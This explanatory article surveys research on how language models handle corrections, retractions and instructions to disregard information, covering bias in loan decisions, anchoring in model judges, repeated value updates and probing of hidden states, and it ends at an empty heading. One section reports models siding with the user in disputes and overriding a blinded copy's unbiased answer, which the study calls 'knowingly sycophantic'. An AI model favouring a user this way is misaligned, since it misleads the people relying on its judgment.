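# Revising a language model's beliefs after new evidence: removing old information from the context or asking the model to disregard it

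## What does it mean to revise a language model's belief?

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A token is a piece of text, roughly four characters or three-quarters of a word in English, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, store what it learned. All other information it can use is in its context, which consists of the user's instructions, the conversation, documents, tool results and the model's own earlier replies.

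Revising a language model's belief means changing what it states or acts on in response to new evidence. For example, a user may have misstated a date or pasted in a draft that relies on a wrong figure. The user can then tell the model to disregard the old information, or remove it from the context and run the model again. Whether these two methods have the same effect depends on how the model receives the conversation.

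### A conversation is one growing text

Chat software supplies a language model's memory of a conversation by sending the whole conversation again at each turn. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", and developers who build on Claude also send the full history every time, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. Developers can even write the assistant's earlier turns by hand, and the model continues from them in the same way as from its own.

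Both companies can also store the conversation history on their own servers, so developers don't have to resend it. The old text still counts as input, and OpenAI bills for all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses again at each step. Servers can reuse the values they computed for tokens already read (the KV cache), which reduces computation without changing the text. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a "working memory", separate from the data the model learned from. On recent Claude models, the context can hold up to a million tokens.

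So when a user types "sorry, that was wrong", the correction goes at the end of the text, the old statement stays where it was, and the model can draw on both in its next answer. Some software does remove or condense earlier text. Anthropic's software can summarise the early part of a long conversation or clear out old tool results, some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages, and on older Claude models the interface strips the model's reasoning from previous turns. But these measures exist to manage space and do not pick out what a user has withdrawn. A summary can easily repeat a withdrawn statement in new words.

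Suppose a user tells an assistant that a company's server logs are in UTC. The log entry for a job reads 23:30, and the cut-off for orders is 22:00 UTC, so the assistant concludes that the job ran 90 minutes late. The user then learns that the logs are in UTC+2, which means the job ran at 21:30 UTC, 30 minutes before the cut-off. If the user types this correction, the context will contain the false premise, the assistant's conclusion from it, and the new fact, in that order. Even if the user deleted the false premise, the assistant's reply would still contain the conclusion that the job ran 90 minutes late.

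### What counts as a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) takes seriously a sceptical argument that a model with only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, has no beliefs. According to this argument, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Pre-training shapes a model's internal states to predict text, and a state that does this well is not defective, even if it is false. The paper argues that later training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for these states, and that models trained this way might well have beliefs.

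An experimenter can leave the dispute open and work with what is observable. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define belief through two quantities. A stated belief is a response y to a question x about what the model believes, drawn from the distribution p(y | x). A behaviour is the choice of an action a from a set of available actions, made as a tool call, which is the way a model operates outside software. (Supporting veganism is a stated belief; booking the vegan restaurant is a behaviour.) A belief shift is then the change in either quantity once some context c has accumulated:

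p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

p(a | x, ∅) → p(a | x, c)

The definition does not depend on whether a model has inner experience. Geng and colleagues note that a model's internal belief can differ from what it says or does.

The researchers ask a question, let the model do something that fills its context, and ask again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5 shifted by 54.7% in its stated beliefs and 40.6% in its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted less in its stated beliefs (24.9%) than in its behaviour (40.0%). Models can also shift without a debate. Grok 4 shifted by 27.2% on political survey questions after reading long texts on the topics. These models are from 2025, and the rates may not hold for current ones. The gap between stated beliefs and behaviour is the more useful finding, because a test that only asks the model what it now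 thinks can miss changes in what it does. The assistant in the server example, for example, might agree that the logs are in UTC+2 and still file a ticket about the late job.

Geng and colleagues also tried to find which sentences caused the shifts. For each survey topic, they replaced the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning with a placeholder and had the models read the rest. The shifts persisted, some a little smaller and some larger, with no consistent direction. The test was small (six texts, ten topics, two models) and its measure of similarity in meaning was crude. Still, the result suggests that deleting the sentences that mention a subject may not undo a text's influence.

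A model's statements and actions can differ, which raises the question of whether "belief" names any one thing. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They presented models with 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, a deduction game called Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they used 16 different prompts, some asking for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked these held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. The probability a capable model stated outright was a fairly good estimate of the inferred number. These results are decent support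 for speaking of a belief in strong models, at least for yes-or-no questions about an unknown fact, the only kind the study covers.

Smolin and Wilder then asked what the belief belongs to. They let a model reason, questioned several copies that shared the same reasoning, and found that the belief had changed during the reasoning. For some purposes, then, the belief belongs to an instance, meaning the weights together with one particular text, rather than to the weights alone. The same weights can produce the answer "late" in one conversation and "early" in another.

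### What "disregard that" can ask for

The phrase covers three different requests, and each has its own right answer.

A correction replaces the old value with a new one, as in "the logs are in UTC+2, not UTC". The assistant should now conclude that the job ran 30 minutes early. A retraction withdraws the old statement without replacing it, as in "I was guessing about UTC, I don't know what zone the logs use". The assistant should now say that it cannot tell whether the job was late, unless something else in the context settles it. In an exclusion, the user wants an answer that does not depend on certain information, even though it may be true. For example, the user might say "leave the log times out of it and go by the customer's account". The information excluded is usually a personal attribute. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language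 Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) studies requests to decide about a loan or a promotion while ignoring the person's race and gender. The model has to give the decision it would have given without knowing these attributes, even though what it was told about them is correct.

A retraction leaves the old value in the model's context without supplying a replacement. This may make it harder to handle than it seems, even though the model has no new fact to take in. Formal theories of belief revision address what else a reasoner should give up when it gives up a premise.

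There are also three ways to revise a belief: add an instruction and leave the old text in place, remove the old text and run the model again, or change the weights. In the server example, removing the old text means deleting the assistant's "90 minutes late" as well as the user's mistake. The choice depends partly on where the belief comes from. The idea that these logs are in UTC exists only in the conversation, so retraining a model to get rid of it would make no sense. But when a model answers "German" to a question about Austria's official language, the belief comes from its weights, and there is no sentence in the context to delete. If that fact changed, a user could state the new one in every conversation, or someone could change the weights. Knowledge editing changes them so that the model holds a different fact, and unlearning changes them so that it behaves as if certain data had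 never been in its training.

### Measuring what remains

A model, unlike a person, can answer the same question again without ever having seen the old information. That second answer is the clean run, and it makes the effect of a disregard instruction measurable. Let x be the context, including the question, e the old statement, i the instruction, and p(y | …) the model's distribution over answers. With d as some distance between two distributions,

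raw influence = d( p(y | x, e), p(y | x) )

residual influence = d( p(y | x, e, i), p(y | x) )

The raw influence is the old statement's effect on the model without an instruction to disregard it. The residual influence is the effect that remains after the instruction. The instruction works if the residual influence is near zero, and it backfires if the residual influence is larger than the raw influence.

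The right clean run depends on the request. For a retraction, it is the context without the old statement or anything derived from it. For a correction, it must state the new value once, because the fair comparison is with a model that was given "UTC+2" from the start. Both distances are then measured to p(y | x, e′), where e′ is the new value. For an exclusion, Christian and Mazor rewrote each of their 65 decision scenarios without race or gender, using "they" because even one "she" would have revealed the person's gender.

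Suppose the question is whether the job missed the cut-off. Hofweber and colleagues propose calculating the strength of a model's belief from token probabilities by dividing the probability that the model assents by the probability that it either assents or dissents. In practice, "yes" and "no" can stand in for all the ways of assenting and dissenting. To use invented numbers, suppose the result is 0.97 when the context holds only the old statement, 0.04 in the clean run, and 0.24 after the user appends the correction. With the plain difference as the distance, the raw influence is 0.93 and the residual is 0.20, so about a fifth of the old statement's effect remains. But the more likely answer is "no" both in the clean run and after the correction, so an experimenter who recorded only the top answer would report that the correction had removed the effect completely.

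When an instruction to ignore information backfires, it has usually overshot. Suppose a model approves a loan with probability 0.60 when it isn't given the applicant's gender, 0.66 when it is, and 0.45 when it is told to ignore the gender. The raw influence is 0.06 and the residual is 0.15, so the instruction has reversed the bias and made it larger.

The choice of distance matters more than it might seem. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Their persuasion score for a context c and a question q is

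KL( p(A | c, q) ‖ p(A | q) ) = Σ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

with the sum over all answers a. This is the raw influence under another name, and it is zero when the context has not changed the answer distribution at all. Its weakness, as Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, is that it gives the size of a change and not its direction. They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the least work needed to shift probability from one distribution to the other when the experimenter sets the cost of each move. Their score is the model's distance from a chosen target answer without the context, minus its distance with it. It is positive if the context moved the model towards the target. In the server example the cost could simply be minutes, so that "60 minutes late" counts as closer to the old answer than "30 minutes early" does.

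Christian and Mazor measure in logits, subtracting the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", which gives the logarithm of the odds. Logits magnify differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. A move from 0.98 to 0.998 is less than two percentage points but about 2.3 logits, and it may not change any decision. A large difference in logits is therefore evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the outcome changed.

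Two limits apply whichever distance is used. When experimenters estimate the distributions by sampling answers, two clean runs will differ a little by chance, so "near zero" can only mean no larger than that difference. The clean run is also a baseline only for measuring influence, since its answer may be wrong. A model given "UTC+2" from the start may add the two hours where it should subtract them, arrive at 01:30 UTC, and report that the job ran 210 minutes late. If it gives the same wrong answer after a correction, the residual influence is zero and the error is in its arithmetic. The same problem can arise with a retraction, because a model given no time zone may assume UTC. The clean run then produces the old answer too, and deleting the user's sentence will not remove it.

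## Does telling a model to ignore information work?

When a user asks a model to ignore information, the information stays in the context, and experiments have mostly found that it still has some influence on the answers. In the most tightly controlled experiment, the instruction moved the model's answers further from those it gave when it had never seen the information. Instructions have worked better in a few tasks, mainly those where the model can work out the right answer from the rest of the text.

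### Race and gender in yes-or-no decisions

The most direct evidence comes from Christian and Mazor's 65 decision scenarios. Each describes a person and ends with a question, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, to which "yes" is always the favourable answer. They wrote eight versions of each scenario, with the person male or female and Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, for a total of 520 prompts. They also added one blinded version of each scenario. They tested all the prompts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

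Each answer's score is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", so raising the score by one multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. Without an instruction to ignore the information, Qwen's answers differed from its blinded answers by an average of 1.34 logits and GPT-4.1's by 3.85. Shifts of that size would raise an even chance of approval to 79% and 98% respectively, although some of them may not have changed a decision.

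The researchers then added different instructions and measured the average distance from the blinded answer again, in logits:

| Added to the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate based on race or gender | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore all gender and race information | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know the person's gender or race? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
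| A redacted copy of the scenario, with the original left in place | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction to disregard race and gender increased their influence. For Qwen, the influence rose from 1.34 logits with no instruction to 2.49 when the model was told to "ignore" them. Qwen did worst when the researchers stated most precisely what they wanted, which was the decision it would have made without the information. Its answers were then four times as far from its blinded answers as they were with no instruction.

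In the last and perhaps most telling row of the table, the user first asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender. The researchers supplied a perfect rewrite as the model's reply, so that a poor redaction could not affect the result. The user then told the model to imagine it had never seen the original and to consider only the redacted text. Although the context now contained everything the model needed for a blinded answer, GPT-4.1's answers still differed by 7.25 logits from those it gave when shown only the redacted text. They were also too favourable on average, while Qwen's were too harsh.

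The instructions helped by another measure, how much each model favoured some groups over others on average. The first three mostly narrowed these gaps, but both models still preferred Black applicants, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of the wordings. With the redacted copy in the context, race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect on either model's answers.

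These two findings are compatible because the gap between groups and the distance from the blinded answer are different quantities. In an invented example, the blinded answer for a loan application is 1.0, and with no instruction the model scores a man at 1.5 and a woman at 2.5. After the instruction, it scores both at 4.0. The gap between them falls from 1.0 to zero, but the average distance from the blinded answer rises from 1.0 to 3.0. Something similar happened with Qwen, whose answers shifted towards "yes" under each of the three instructions. The "if you didn't know" wording made a "yes" much more likely, especially when the blinded answer was "no".

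Errors can also cancel when bias is averaged across scenarios. If a model favours women by two logits in one case and men by two logits in another, its average gender bias is zero even though both decisions are biased. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits when it had no instruction and disfavoured them by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing their gender. Qwen shifted in the opposite direction in the same scenario, from slightly favouring women (0.22) to disfavouring them by 1.19 after the instruction not to discriminate.

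Which measure matters depends on the user's goal. A bank worried about unequal approval rates gets some benefit from a narrower gap. But the purpose of excluding information is to get the decision the model would have made without it, and the instructions failed to do that.

### Asking a copy that never saw the information

A clean run can also be a remedy if the model can request one itself. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for this. The model reads the full scenario and the instruction, writes a redacted prompt, and uses the tool to send it to a fresh copy of itself. The copy answers from the redacted prompt alone, and the original model receives that answer before replying to the user.

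The models seldom used the tool when calling it was optional. When the user told them to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. With the "if you didn't know" wording, the rates were 8% and 35%, and with "do not discriminate" they were close to zero. The calls were made in roughly the right cases, since both models almost never made one when the scenario included no information about race or gender.

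The models' redactions did not always hide the person's race or gender. GPT-4.1 never stated either outright in these calls, but it kept gendered pronouns in 33% of them after "ignore" and in 18% after "if you didn't know". Qwen kept them in 78% and 65%, respectively, and in some calls it also named the race or gender. Sometimes the model sent the copy the scenario without the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

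The researchers therefore split the problem in two. They wrote correct redactions themselves, showed each model a "yes" or a "no" from its blinded copy, and measured how far the model followed it. If b is the copy's probability of answering "yes", the probability that the whole procedure ends in "yes" is

p(yes) = b · p(yes | copy: yes) + (1 − b) · p(yes | copy: no)

Suppose b is 0.70 and the model follows its copy 95% of the time, whichever answer the copy gives. The result is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68, close to the blinded answer of 0.70. Both models mostly followed their copies. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

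This result shows that the second half of the procedure works well when the first half is done perfectly. It doesn't show that a model with this tool will reliably hide information from itself, since the models in the experiment usually didn't call the tool and often made mistakes in the redaction when they did. A developer could fix the skipped calls by having the software make the call every time. System 2 Attention, a method in which a model rewrites its prompt and answers from the rewrite, relies on a similar idea. Neither method can help a model answer as if it hadn't learned a fact in training, because a fresh copy has the same weights.

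The same researchers also tested the effect of telling a model which side of a dispute was the user's. They wrote 60 disputes about issues such as shared housing, inheritance and custody, and gave the models both parties' full accounts, with one labelled as the user's. The model had to answer "You" or "Them". Only the labels and the order of the accounts changed between versions, so a model that judged the dispute on its content would support the same party every time. But Qwen's support for a position was 16.1 logits stronger when that position was the user's, and GPT-4.1's was 9.3 logits stronger.

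Qwen's bias toward the user stayed above 11 logits with every instruction. GPT-4.1's bias fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits when the user told it to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. When the user told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, its bias reversed, to 5.9 logits against the user.

For the blinded version, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy in 79% of cases. The rate was 83% when the copy had sided with the user and 76% when it hadn't. Qwen showed the same pattern, at 94% and 89%, but these figures are inconsistent with the overall rate of 85% that Christian and Mazor also report, which should fall between them. The remaining bias was much smaller than with instructions alone, but still significant.

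Christian and Mazor conclude that both models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they had an unbiased answer available and overrode it in the user's favour. The data don't establish this, because the label marking the user's side was still in the context when the model gave its final answer, and could have biased that answer just as it biased the original one. So the overrides look like another case of residual influence. They are easier to spot than most because the transcript contains both the blinded answer and the final one.

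### Numbers the model should disregard

People also find it hard to ignore information. In studies of hindsight bias, people who know an outcome estimate what they would have thought beforehand, and knowing the outcome biases their estimates. Christian and Mazor cite experiments in which the bias persisted after researchers told participants to overcome it, and others in which people struggled to simulate ignorance even with an incentive to do it well. Judges make the same demand when they tell jurors to disregard something they have heard, as do newspapers when they retract a story. The similarity is suggestive, but it does not show that people and models share a mechanism. A language model reads its whole context again for each new answer, so an old sentence may keep influencing it for reasons unrelated to human memory.

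People show a related effect called anchoring, in which a number they saw earlier pulls a later estimate toward it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of UN members were African countries. They estimated 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65.

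Lou and Sun (2024) ran an early test of whether language models can disregard an anchor on request, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*. They used questions from a prediction game, 12 of which came with a low or a high prediction attributed to one of the game's experts. One asked for the temperature in Ottawa, with predictions of 60°F and 76°F. GPT-4o's average answers to the two versions were 15.3 degrees apart, so it nearly copied the prediction it saw. When the researchers told it to ignore the prediction, the difference was 15.6 degrees. The instruction narrowed the gap on some other questions, but Lou and Sun found no significant improvement overall in either GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Their wording may have weakened the instruction, since it introduced the number as "an answer from a PTF expert" (PTF is the game) before asking the model to ignore it. Showing GPT-4 both predictions at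 once worked better on the eight questions where the two fell on either side of its original answer. For Ottawa, it answered 68.5 degrees, compared with 68 when it saw no prediction.

Companies already use language models as judges to score other models' output, and Kapetanovic and colleagues studied anchors in this setting. A text that fails is often revised and scored again, and the old score may still be in the context. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions. In C0, the judge saw only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In C1, the prompt added that the text was a revision. In C2, it also gave an attempt number and a random prior score below the pass mark of 4.

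Although the texts were the same in all three conditions, seven of the eight models scored them lower in C2 than in C0. Average scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior score, because C2 also contains the attempt number. Scoring the texts lower could also be rational, since nothing indicated to the judge that the prior score was random, and a real one would be some evidence of quality.

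That explanation doesn't apply when the prompt tells the judge to disregard the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on one summarisation task with an instruction to disregard "any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata". Without the instruction, the average score was 4.25 in C0 and 3.82 in C2, a drop of 0.43. With it, the scores were 4.50 and 4.04, a drop of 0.46. The instruction did stop the value of the prior score from affecting the rating. Without it, each additional point of prior score had raised the rating by about 0.27 points. But the presence of the metadata still lowered the rating by about as much as before.

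These four averages also show that how well the instruction seems to work depends on which clean run is used for comparison. The instruction raised the rating by a quarter of a point even in C0, where there was nothing to disregard. The instructed judge's rating in C2 is only 0.20 below the uninstructed C0 rating of 4.25, so by that comparison the instruction seems to remove about half of the influence. If the instructed C0 rating of 4.50 is used instead, the instruction removes none of it. The second comparison is better for a company that gives all its judges the same prompt, because the instruction then raises every text's rating and leaves revised texts at the same disadvantage. Christian and Mazor's blinded prompts apparently carried no such instruction, so part of the distance they measured may come from the added sentence rather than from race or gender, although the person who types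 the instruction gets the altered answer either way.

The same instruction worked better on labels than on scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check messaging campaigns against a company's rules, in 219 cases where human reviewers had set the correct label. A wrong earlier label in the context lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the instruction, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there. The estimate is uncertain by about five points in either direction, but it is clearly better than with no instruction. In another 222 cases, which an older classifier had got wrong, including the classifier's label cut the share that GPT-4.1 corrected from 21.6% to 11.3%. With the instruction, the label still cut that share, but by less, from 29.7% to 22.5%.

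### Where instructions have helped

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that models can ignore information on request. The study took 100 school arithmetic problems and created many variations of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. For example, a problem about buying tickets for fairground rides might mention that the girl's neighbour travels eight kilometres to the bus station every day. These sentences distracted Codex and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models of the time. Of the original problems they could solve with a standard prompt, the models solved every variation for no more than 18%. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" consistently improved accuracy, and so did including an example problem that contained a distracting sentence.

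The difference between this task and the loan decisions probably explains much of the contrast. The fairground problem has a correct answer, and a model that works through it properly doesn't need the neighbour's journey, so the instruction only has to encourage careful work. When a user asks what the model would have decided about an applicant of unknown gender, the model can't calculate the answer and has to predict its own behaviour in a situation it isn't in.

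Instructions not to discriminate do better when researchers judge them by differences between groups. Christian and Mazor adapted their scenarios from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023), which compared a model's responses to the same case for people of different race, gender and age. They summarise that study and a similar one as showing that asking a model to avoid bias helps somewhat with some models, but often makes the model less sensitive to facts that should count. This fits their own finding that instructions mostly narrow the gaps between groups while moving individual answers away from what they should be.

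Measurements on the older dataset are also harder to interpret because its text, which a language model generated, varies in more than the attributes under study. Christian and Mazor sorted the prompts into 1,890 sets that should have been identical except for race, but 91% of the sets differed in other ways. In a military recruiting scenario, for instance, the text describes 60-year-old recruits as "young", "older" or "elderly" depending on their race and gender. Some of a model's apparent bias on this dataset could be a response to these differences in wording.

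A warning about a source can work where a bare request to ignore it might not. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had four models check whether an answer cited an internet standard that a later one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and in some conditions also a line from an amendment record. The researchers deleted half of the replacements from this record, so that its line on 24 outdated standards read "in force". The table gives the number of those 24 that each judge caught:

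| Judge | Texts only | With the faulty record | With the record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

After a warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements, three of the four judges returned to making about as many catches as they had without the record, although for Claude the change was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The judges' old mistakes also returned. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 had wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. With the faulty record, which was correct about these standards, it flagged none of them, and with the warning it flagged 8 again. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a return to relying on the texts, not as better use of the record. Successfully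 ignoring the record would produce the same pattern, since a model that did so would make the same errors as one that never saw it.

However, the warning differed from an instruction to disregard the record because it gave the judges a true reason to doubt the record and left them free to use it. The evidence against the record was also in the context. Shah and colleagues suggest that either the specific reason or the visible evidence could explain why their warning worked better than Kapetanovic and colleagues' instruction. Neither applies to a loan applicant's gender, because it is not an error and nothing else in the application contradicts it.

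Reasoning before answering may also help. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions with anchors and counted how often each model showed a clear anchoring effect. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that reason at length before answering, showed it least often, on 22% and 25% of questions. GPT-4o was close behind at 27%, and the other eight ranged from 35% to 61%. But the models differ in many other ways, which could explain the gap.

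Results are less encouraging when only the prompt changes, not the model. Huang and colleagues had two small models first set out a standard for their answer and then reconsider. This cut the share of anchored questions from 35% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B but did not help Qwen2.5-7B (40% before and 41% after). Asking the models to think carefully helped neither. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' summarisation task, step-by-step analysis increased the drop in GPT-4.1's rating from 0.43 to 0.63 points. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was also among the seven judges that lowered their scores in C2.

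GPT-4.1, released in 2025, is the newest model given a plain instruction to ignore something in any of these experiments. Shah and colleagues' judges are more recent, but they received a warning instead. Christian and Mazor also made both of their models answer with a single word, so neither could reason first. A current model that can reason at length before answering might do better. Christian and Mazor have published their 585 prompts, so this would be easy to test.

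## When a value changes, does the model use the new one?

The simplest correction replaces one value with another before the model has used the first to draw a conclusion. In the server example, the user might write "the logs are in UTC+2, not UTC" before asking whether the job was late. This should be easier than ignoring an applicant's gender, because the model has a definite new value to use and no earlier conclusion to revise. Strong models usually follow a single clear correction. Errors become common when the same value changes many times, although some models handle hundreds of changes and others have trouble after two.

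### Many changes to the same value

Psychologists use the term proactive interference for cases where something a person learned earlier disturbs their recall of something newer. For example, someone who has had several phone numbers may give an old one by mistake. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a test called PI-LLM to measure the same effect in language models. The model reads a stream in which a fixed set of categories keep receiving new values, and it must then report only the last value of each. A short stream might look like this:

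```
visual art: Braque
tools: hook remover
visual art: Pollock
tools: plunger
```

The right answers are "Pollock" and "plunger". The main experiment randomly mixed 46 categories, each with 3 to 400 values.

Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of n, the number of values per category:

accuracy ≈ a − b · log n

On this curve, accuracy falls as much between 10 and 20 values as it does between 100 and 200. Larger models declined more slowly, but a longer context window made no significant difference. Most of the wrong answers were old values. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the last one. With more updates, they gave older values, and eventually they often gave values that had never appeared in the stream. People also make mistakes on tasks like this, but Wang and Sun cite research in which people's accuracy levels off as old values accumulate.

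The researchers then inserted instructions late in the stream to ignore earlier input, such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art". This raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 values per category, and made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Errors clustered around the instruction, and models often chose values from just before it. In another prompt, the researchers first asked the models where in the text the answer would be. The models correctly said it would be at the end, but their answers were no more accurate.

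A fake exchange worked better. In it, the user asked for all the current values, the assistant gave made-up answers, and the user announced a new list. With this exchange in the stream, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values per category as it normally did with 30 to 45. But the exchange removed only part of the interference. Only 120 updates came after it, fewer than three per category, so the test would have been easy for a model that disregarded everything before the exchange.

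In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test on 39 models, including newer ones. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. Every model did better overall when asked for the first value instead, whereas in people new material usually disturbs recall of old material more than old material disturbs recall of new. The models varied widely on a score that combines accuracy at all the update counts. Out of a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 got 170, GPT-5 got 99 and OpenAI's o1 got 22. Model size did not predict this score, contrary to Wang and Sun's result.

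Both tests ask for dozens of values at once, which makes them quite different from an ordinary correction. To measure the effect of this, Wang and Sun kept the length of the stream fixed and varied the number of categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when asked for two values, but less than 5% of the time when asked for 46. In Chattaraj and Raj's test, 42.5% of the errors on the latest value were failures to give any value, which is a different problem from giving an old one.

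### One correction compared with many

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ask the model for one value at a time. Their benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), records where each wrong answer came from. For example, a user's meal preference might change from gluten-free to Mediterranean. If the model then answers "gluten-free", it has given an old value of the right variable, which the researchers call stale binding. If it answers "jazz", it has confused meal preference with another variable.

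The core of CICM is 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about food, music or ways of learning. Even when the preference in question had changed only once, Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value in 47% of dialogues. But in half of the dialogues, the user later says they are "still thinking about" the old value, which a reader could reasonably take as another change of mind. Guo and colleagues reworded that message to say the old value was an earlier choice and no longer current. In the 120 affected dialogues with a single change, Qwen's correct answers rose from 27 to 96, and GPT-4o's from 97 to 117.

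GPT-4o, a model from 2024, followed a single clear correction in 97.5% of these dialogues. The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra check the labels on 50 dialogues from another part of the benchmark, where the value changed either once or four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the current value in all 50.

Larger numbers of changes separate the models. In a simple test where a variable changed repeatedly among unrelated lines, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was between 70% and 91% with two old values, depending on the length of the text, and between 38% and 51% with eight. GPT-4o still answered 43 of 50 questions correctly with 64 old values. A harder test gave an identifier, such as a meeting room's, 256 old values over a long conversation, and then mentioned one of them again as obsolete. The table gives the number of answers out of 36, with GPT-4o and Qwen allowed one sentence of reasoning and the others allowed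 to reason at length:

| Model | Current value | Old value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 32 |

GPT-4o answered all 36 questions correctly when neutral text replaced the old values, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain its failures. GPT-5 got a perfect score in this test but a middling one in Chattaraj and Raj's, probably because here it had only one value to report.

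The studies disagree about which old value a model is most likely to give by mistake. With 64 old values, GPT-4o made seven errors, and each time it gave one of the two most recent of them. But Chattaraj and Raj found that models leaned towards the earliest values when there were few updates.

Even a message calling the old value obsolete can make a small model more likely to answer with an old value if it comes shortly before the question. Guo and colleagues moved such a message while keeping everything else that mattered the same. Qwen gave an old value 14.8% of the time when the message was 20 to 32 messages before the question, and 36.7% when it was 2 to 8 messages before. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either position. This suggests that someone correcting a small model may do better to write "the logs are in UTC+2" without adding "not UTC", although the experiment moved a later reminder,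 not the correction itself.

### Reading the new value inside the model

A model that answers with an old value may have lost track of the new one, or it may have kept it and failed to use it. Guo and colleagues used a probe to distinguish these possibilities. While a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. Here it had to pick the current value from 21 candidates, using the final hidden state just before the model answered:

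q(v | h) = softmax(Wh + b)ᵥ

Here, h is the hidden state, W and b are the numbers the probe learns, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The researchers tested the probe on dialogues it had not been trained on. When the model had answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. After adjusting for length, these figures were about 7 percentage points lower than when the model had answered correctly. When the researchers retrained the probe on shuffled labels as a check, the probability fell to between 3% and 6%.

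The result shows that the hidden state still contained enough information to identify the new value, but not that the model was using that information. The researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it may rely on a pattern that has no effect on the model's output. It would also be misleading to say that the model believed the new value and reported the old one, because the probe measures information that a classifier can recover, and the model's stated belief was the old value.

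*Lost with a Map* (2026) examined 304 updates in task-oriented dialogues. Its readouts could usually recover each value, old or new, at the place where the user had mentioned it. But at the point where the model had to act, they did little better than chance at identifying which value was current. Guo and colleagues' dialogues, by contrast, end with a question that names the variable, which may prompt the model to bring the current value into the hidden state. Their finding may therefore not extend to models that have to act on an update without a direct question about it.

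### Attention drift

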